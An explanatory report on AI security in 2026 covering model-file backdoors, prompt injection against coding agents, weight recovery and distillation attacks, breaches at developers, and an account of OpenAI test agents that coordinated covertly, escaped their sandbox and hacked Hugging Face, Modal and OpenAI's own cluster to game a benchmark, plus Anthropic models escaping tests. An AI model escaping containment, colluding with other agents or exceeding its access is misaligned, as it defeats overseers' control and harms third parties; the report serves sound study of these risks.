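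Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, has largely replaced pickle for sharing model weights. A safetensors file contains the weights as plain numbers, along with their names, sizes and positions. It has no instructions to run, so a program loads it just by copying the numbers into memory. This is a stronger defence than scanning because it doesn't depend on recognising each new attack.

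The safetensors format protects the user's computer from malicious code that a pickle file could run when loaded, but a model with a backdoor behaves the same way in either format. Some models also come with separate Python code that the user has to run, which brings back the risk of malicious code. A signature can show who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, but the publisher may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

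### Coding and scanning agents that the code misleads

AI agents that write code or search it for flaws also read text from strangers, such as code comments, documentation and bug reports. A language model can mistake this text for instructions, a problem known as prompt injection. An attacker might use a comment to claim that an earlier audit cleared a function, so that the agent skips it, or to tell the agent to install a package or reveal a password.

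The harness can limit the damage by running the agent on an isolated machine with no passwords and no internet access. A person or an ordinary program can approve any action outside that machine. These limits protect the company, but they don't help find a flaw that the agent has decided to ignore. A second agent that reads the same misleading comment may make the same mistake, so it helps to have one agent search a copy of the code without comments. However, that agent loses useful explanations, and names in the code can still mislead it.

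In the LiteLLM case, the attackers had altered the scanner itself, so they didn't need to mislead an agent. To guard against both problems, a tool that only needs to read code shouldn't have access to the passwords for publishing it.

### Recovering weights from a model's answers

Someone with an ordinary account can try to copy a model through its public interface. They might calculate some of its weights from its outputs, or train another model to imitate its answers.

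Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried the first approach in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In its last step, a language model turns a list of internal numbers, *x*, into a score for every token it knows. It does this by multiplying *x* by a large table of weights, *W*:

scores = W × x

Suppose a toy model has two internal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens. Each output has five scores, one per token, but the two numbers determine all of them, so the scores are related to each other in the same way in every output. Someone who collects enough complete outputs can work out that there are only two internal numbers and then reconstruct *W*, the matrix that converts them into scores, apart from the choice of coordinates.

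The researchers recovered this last layer from two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

The method recovers only a small part of a model. If a model has 100 billion weights, 8,000 internal numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its last layer holds 800 million weights, or 0.8% of the total. The earlier layers don't follow such a simple equation, so the same calculation can't recover them.

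### Imitating a model through distillation

The second approach is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. The weaker model has its own weights and may have a different design, but it gains some of the stronger model's skills. It doesn't automatically inherit the stronger model's rules about what to refuse. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and the dispute is about doing this to a competitor's model without permission.

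In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September the company had found campaigns from seven Chinese AI developers since its first disclosure. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for three companies, although it may also have become better at detecting such campaigns.

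Other developers report similar activity. In February, Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that Chinese developers were targeting Google's newest models. The Information based its report on two unnamed people.

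Many campaigns try to extract a model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. These steps can teach another model how to solve a problem, not just the answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt in July 2026 to make its models reproduce this reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't say how often the attempts succeeded.

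### How strong the accusations are

The developers can see account details, payments and network addresses, so they have good evidence about who sent the requests. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. The companies also gain if governments restrict their Chinese competitors, and Anthropic cites the campaigns when it argues for limits on chip exports. China's government rejects the accusations, and Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

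The NSA, CISA and FBI support the companies' account in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six Chinese companies and describe distillation as the core of those companies' AI strategy. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 wasn't released until August 2025, months after R1. This timeline error doesn't disprove the campaigns, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

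It is also unclear how much the copying helped. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't measure them precisely. The number of exchanges indicates how much effort went into copying a model but doesn't measure the quality of the copy. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that the American companies also face accusations of using other people's data without permission.

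### Rate limits, account checks and detection

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. This stops one account from collecting millions of answers, but a distiller can spread the requests across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account. With a limit of 100 a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to send as many. Such a limit would make copying harder, but it would also restrict legitimate customers whose coding agents send hundreds of requests a day. It would not have stopped the July campaign at OpenAI, which averaged about four requests per user over its two busiest days.

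Developers can make new accounts harder to get by verifying identities and payment details and looking for many accounts that share a connection. Distillers respond by using stolen cards and keys or buying access from resellers. According to Anthropic, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

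Detection systems look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. Nobody knows how many accounts detection misses.

The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. This could work even when distillers would respond to a ban by opening new accounts. But a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why.

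The best evidence for a defence concerns hidden reasoning, which some AI services send to the customer's computer in encrypted form and get back with the next request. In a paper from August 2026, outside researchers showed that they could get a weaker model from the same company to write out the encrypted reasoning in plain text. The method worked on services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks after the companies acknowledged the report.

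OpenAI has also tested its newer defences against automated attackers that adapt to each response. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and a low average success rate doesn't rule out individual methods that work well. Anthropic describes a developer that tried more than 12,000 ways to extract Claude's reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

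Hiding the reasoning may also protect less than the companies hope. OpenAI trained two copies of a model on another model's work, one with the exact reasoning and one with the summaries that ordinary users see. The copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested. With less, the copy trained on summaries did better.

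Distillers can also avoid the developer's interface by buying records of other people's conversations with a model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that these conversations come from legitimate accounts, which makes the practice hard to stop. The developer sees only a customer using the service normally, and the model has already given its answers by the time someone sells the record.

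## Break-ins, company reports and audits: security at AI developers in practice

No public report confirms the theft of weights from a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The nearest cases are leaks by people who already had a copy. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with approved researchers, and in 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. Intruders have several times broken into AI developers and the platforms they use, and have taken design details, passwords and private data.

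### Break-ins and leaks before July 2026

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a staff forum. Two people familiar with the incident told The New York Times that the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. According to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of the Times article, executives told staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual. The public learned of the breach about 15 months after staff did.

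OpenAI says it found and fixed the underlying problem, according to Vumetric's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024). The New York Times article doesn't explain how the company noticed the hacker or how long the access lasted. A limit on outgoing data, which helps protect large weight files, would have done little to stop this theft.

In the best-known insider theft, a Google engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design, according to Thiergart (2025) in *Security*. US prosecutors charged the engineer, Linwei Ding, in March 2024 and alleged that he had uploaded files to a personal account for about a year.

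In May 2024, an intruder broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face and accessed passwords and keys belonging to Spaces, the company's service for hosting AI applications. BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets* reports that the company detected the access in the week of 27 May, revoked the exposed keys, emailed the affected users and hired outside experts.

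Anthropic had three lapses in the spring of 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at AI developers, describes two from March. A wrong setting in the software that manages Anthropic's web content revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview too early, and the company accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code.

The third lapse was more serious. A handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2026) summarises. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* adds that the group worked out the model's web address from the way Anthropic formats its addresses. Anthropic says the breach stayed within the contractor's systems.

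The group could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't copy its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But Anthropic's plan to restrict the model to chosen partners failed on the first day, and the group didn't need to break the protections around the weights.

### How OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and then into part of OpenAI's own network. The company was using ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 tasks, to measure how well several models could write exploits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model, which ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

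OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone and without internet access, but they left messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had used the server as a message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The agents were looking for ways to pass the test. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most agents already had the secret that their task asked for. But they had read online that ExploitGym also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, so they kept looking for more information. OpenAI's own version of the test didn't include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

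The agents first took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company. *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer later confirmed that they had compromised an account there. The agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and later reached hundreds of stored passwords and keys at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026). They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data and does not mention any theft of model weights.

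Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company detected them within days, using an AI model that sorts security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. It doesn't give the exact time the attack was contained. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

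Safeguards on commercial AI models slowed the investigation. Hugging Face wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the services it tried first blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and finished in hours what would usually take days.

OpenAI took much longer to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package server. The security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, but the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board. An alert on 19 July led to a full investigation, more than seven weeks after the team first saw the activity. The next day, OpenAI connected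 the activity to the Hugging Face attack, and it disclosed its role on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which uses AI to read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this attack, so the result may overstate how well the system would catch a different attack.

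### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin checking its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that six of these runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. All six runs took place in a test environment run by Irregular, the company behind the FrontierCyber benchmark. Someone had left internet access open by mistake, and the models had been told they had no access.

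The earliest break-in dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office argues that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The three-month delay supports this criticism. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from such tests. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs involved in the incidents.

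Anthropic paused its cyber tests and built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. It also asked outside testers to follow the new rules in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should confirm that the environment is sealed before each test, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor every run as it happens. OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks support another of the rules, which is to check that each task has a solution, since models often look for forbidden routes when a task is impossible.

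Anthropic also tested whether flawed training could produce such behaviour. It trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating or could be modified to reward it. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such attacks, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that the public models are safe. Two of Anthropic's named models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were among those involved in the real break-ins.

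### What the developers promise

Anthropic has weakened its most demanding promise about security. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous models, used to commit it to pause development if it couldn't provide the required protections. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped this commitment and made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. GovAI also notes that Anthropic didn't lower any protections it already had.

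Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It relies on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models, and on a public list of goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It also has rules for outside review and for what the company may redact.

In the October 2026 version of the roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. By 1 January 2027, it wants central records of all critical AI development work, so that AI models can search them for signs of theft or sabotage. The company has redacted parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't fully check its progress. It warns that it can't guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers.

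The roadmap gives some evidence on whether isolated networks are practical. In May, Anthropic doubted they were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had done less on the physical security such a network would need. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, an idea related to Rinberg and colleagues' method.

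Anthropic says some of its improvements are already in place. Since April it has cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These changes match what RAND recommends, but Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts still have permanent access.

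OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra protection during development, not just at release, for models that reach or are likely to reach its "Critical" capability level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports this rule but says its details are vague or missing, and adds that a risky internal model might never undergo the tests that would place it at that level. In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

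The rules for Astra became stricter after the Hugging Face attack:

- OpenAI requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model of Astra's class uses tools. For models that only match GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule covers training and tests.
- After a severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.
- OpenAI is building stronger barriers around untrusted work, so that a break-in at one point doesn't open the way to the internet or other internal networks.
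- It is further restricting access to model weights.

The first two rules mainly protect against a model that misbehaves, while the last two also help against thieves. Monitoring works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning in training, because that could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. However, it found that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning.

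The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties RAND's security levels to what a model can do. It recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks and roughly SL4 for one that could automate AI research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind argues that strict security at one company achieves much less if its competitors don't match it.

### Estimates of SL2 and SL3

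*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, but doesn't give the basis for this estimate. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, thought most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, while some were much further behind. Her industry contacts probably make her view well informed, but she presented it as her own estimate and said no one had stated these levels publicly.

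The two estimates don't show that security improved between 2025 and 2026, because different people made them without a shared test. A single level can also hide large differences within a company. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. It also limits outgoing data, but it does this through its network, while SL4 requires limits in hardware. A company can have several SL4 measures and still fall short of SL3 if it lacks one of the basic ones.

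The incidents of 2026 give reason to doubt that the developers meet SL3 across all their systems. Someone with a contractor's access helped outsiders use Mythos Preview, and agents that started inside OpenAI's network took control of a research cluster. But none of these intruders is known to have tried to copy weights, which may have better protection than test servers. The agents at OpenAI also used previously unknown flaws and worked in large numbers, so their success doesn't prove that an ordinary criminal group could do the same.

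### What outsiders may check

Outsiders have little right to check security at AI developers. In late July, the California broadcaster KQED reported that no law in force required developers to tell the public about incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, although California does require hacked companies to disclose data breaches.

The European Union has gone furthest, with an AI Act that requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes one way to comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer decides which attackers it must be able to stop, but these must include insiders and outside attackers without state backing, roughly the groups that SL3 covers. The developer describes its protections to the European Commission's AI Office and must report a serious breach, such as stolen weights, within five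 days.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and sent requests for information that month. It can fine a developer that gives false answers, which makes these requests a stronger check than the companies' voluntary reports.

In the United States, Illinois will require audits from 2028. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. NIST has drafted a profile that applies its general cybersecurity guidance to AI. Companies can use it to plan their defences, but NIST doesn't inspect them.

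| Check | Must developers take part? | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No, but the AI Act still applies to them | At most, summaries by the companies |
| Commission's information requests | Yes | No regular publication of the answers |
| Illinois audits | Yes, from 2028 | Nothing until the audits begin |
| White House accord | No | Whatever the companies release |
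| NIST profile | No | The guidance, but no findings about any company |

The most detailed public findings so far come from a 91-page review of the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to carry out. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the warnings that OpenAI had missed in May and June and most of the later attack on its own network. The review is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it covers too little to establish how well OpenAI's security team responded.

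### Why the public record is misleading

The public hears about a theft only if the company notices it and then someone discloses it. Suppose companies notice half of all thefts and half of those become public, so the public hears about one in four. If three thefts had taken place, there would still be a 42% chance (0.75³) that none had become public. Several thefts of frontier weights could therefore have happened even though none has been confirmed.

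Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI kept the 2023 break-in private but published a long account of the 2026 attack. Hugging Face had already announced the 2026 break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the whole incident secret. OpenAI might have disclosed it anyway, but incidents that affect another company are more likely to come out than those confined to one.

By late July 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their models had escaped from tests. KQED notes that other developers' silence doesn't mean they had no such incidents. Anthropic found its six runs because it searched for them, and a company that never searched would have seemed to have a better record. Ranking developers by number of known incidents would therefore penalise those that search most thoroughly and publish most.

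Publishing a full description of a company's defences would help attackers find the gaps, but redactions also let a company hide weaknesses that are merely embarrassing. Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to its full-time staff, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company, but all of these are insiders.

### The case for confidential outside testing

Confidential testing is meant to avoid this problem. Outside experts see the details, try to break in, and report the weaknesses privately so that the company can fix them before a thief finds them. The public learns only the overall result. Nevo's proposal for regular attacks by US intelligence and military hackers is a demanding version of this idea.

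Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that US and British government testers "materially improved the security of our systems". That work was about safeguards against misuse, so it is only indirect evidence that similar testing would help protect weights.

Outside testers can also create risks. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations from a testing company's environment, and outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. Testers who know a developer's weaknesses are worth attacking, so they need strong security too. Government testers may be better at keeping secrets, but some developers might not want to show a state that also runs hacking operations how to break into their systems.

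Outsiders also have to take confidential results on trust. If the company chooses the testers, pays them and decides which systems they may attack, a good result may be little evidence that its weakest points are secure. Testers could publish more without helping attackers, including when they tested, which kind of attacker they imitated, which systems were off limits and whether they reached the model weights. They could also set a deadline for fixes, as in coordinated disclosure of software flaws, and then report how many serious weaknesses remained unfixed.

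Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies. The proposal is meant to cover who pays the evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence.
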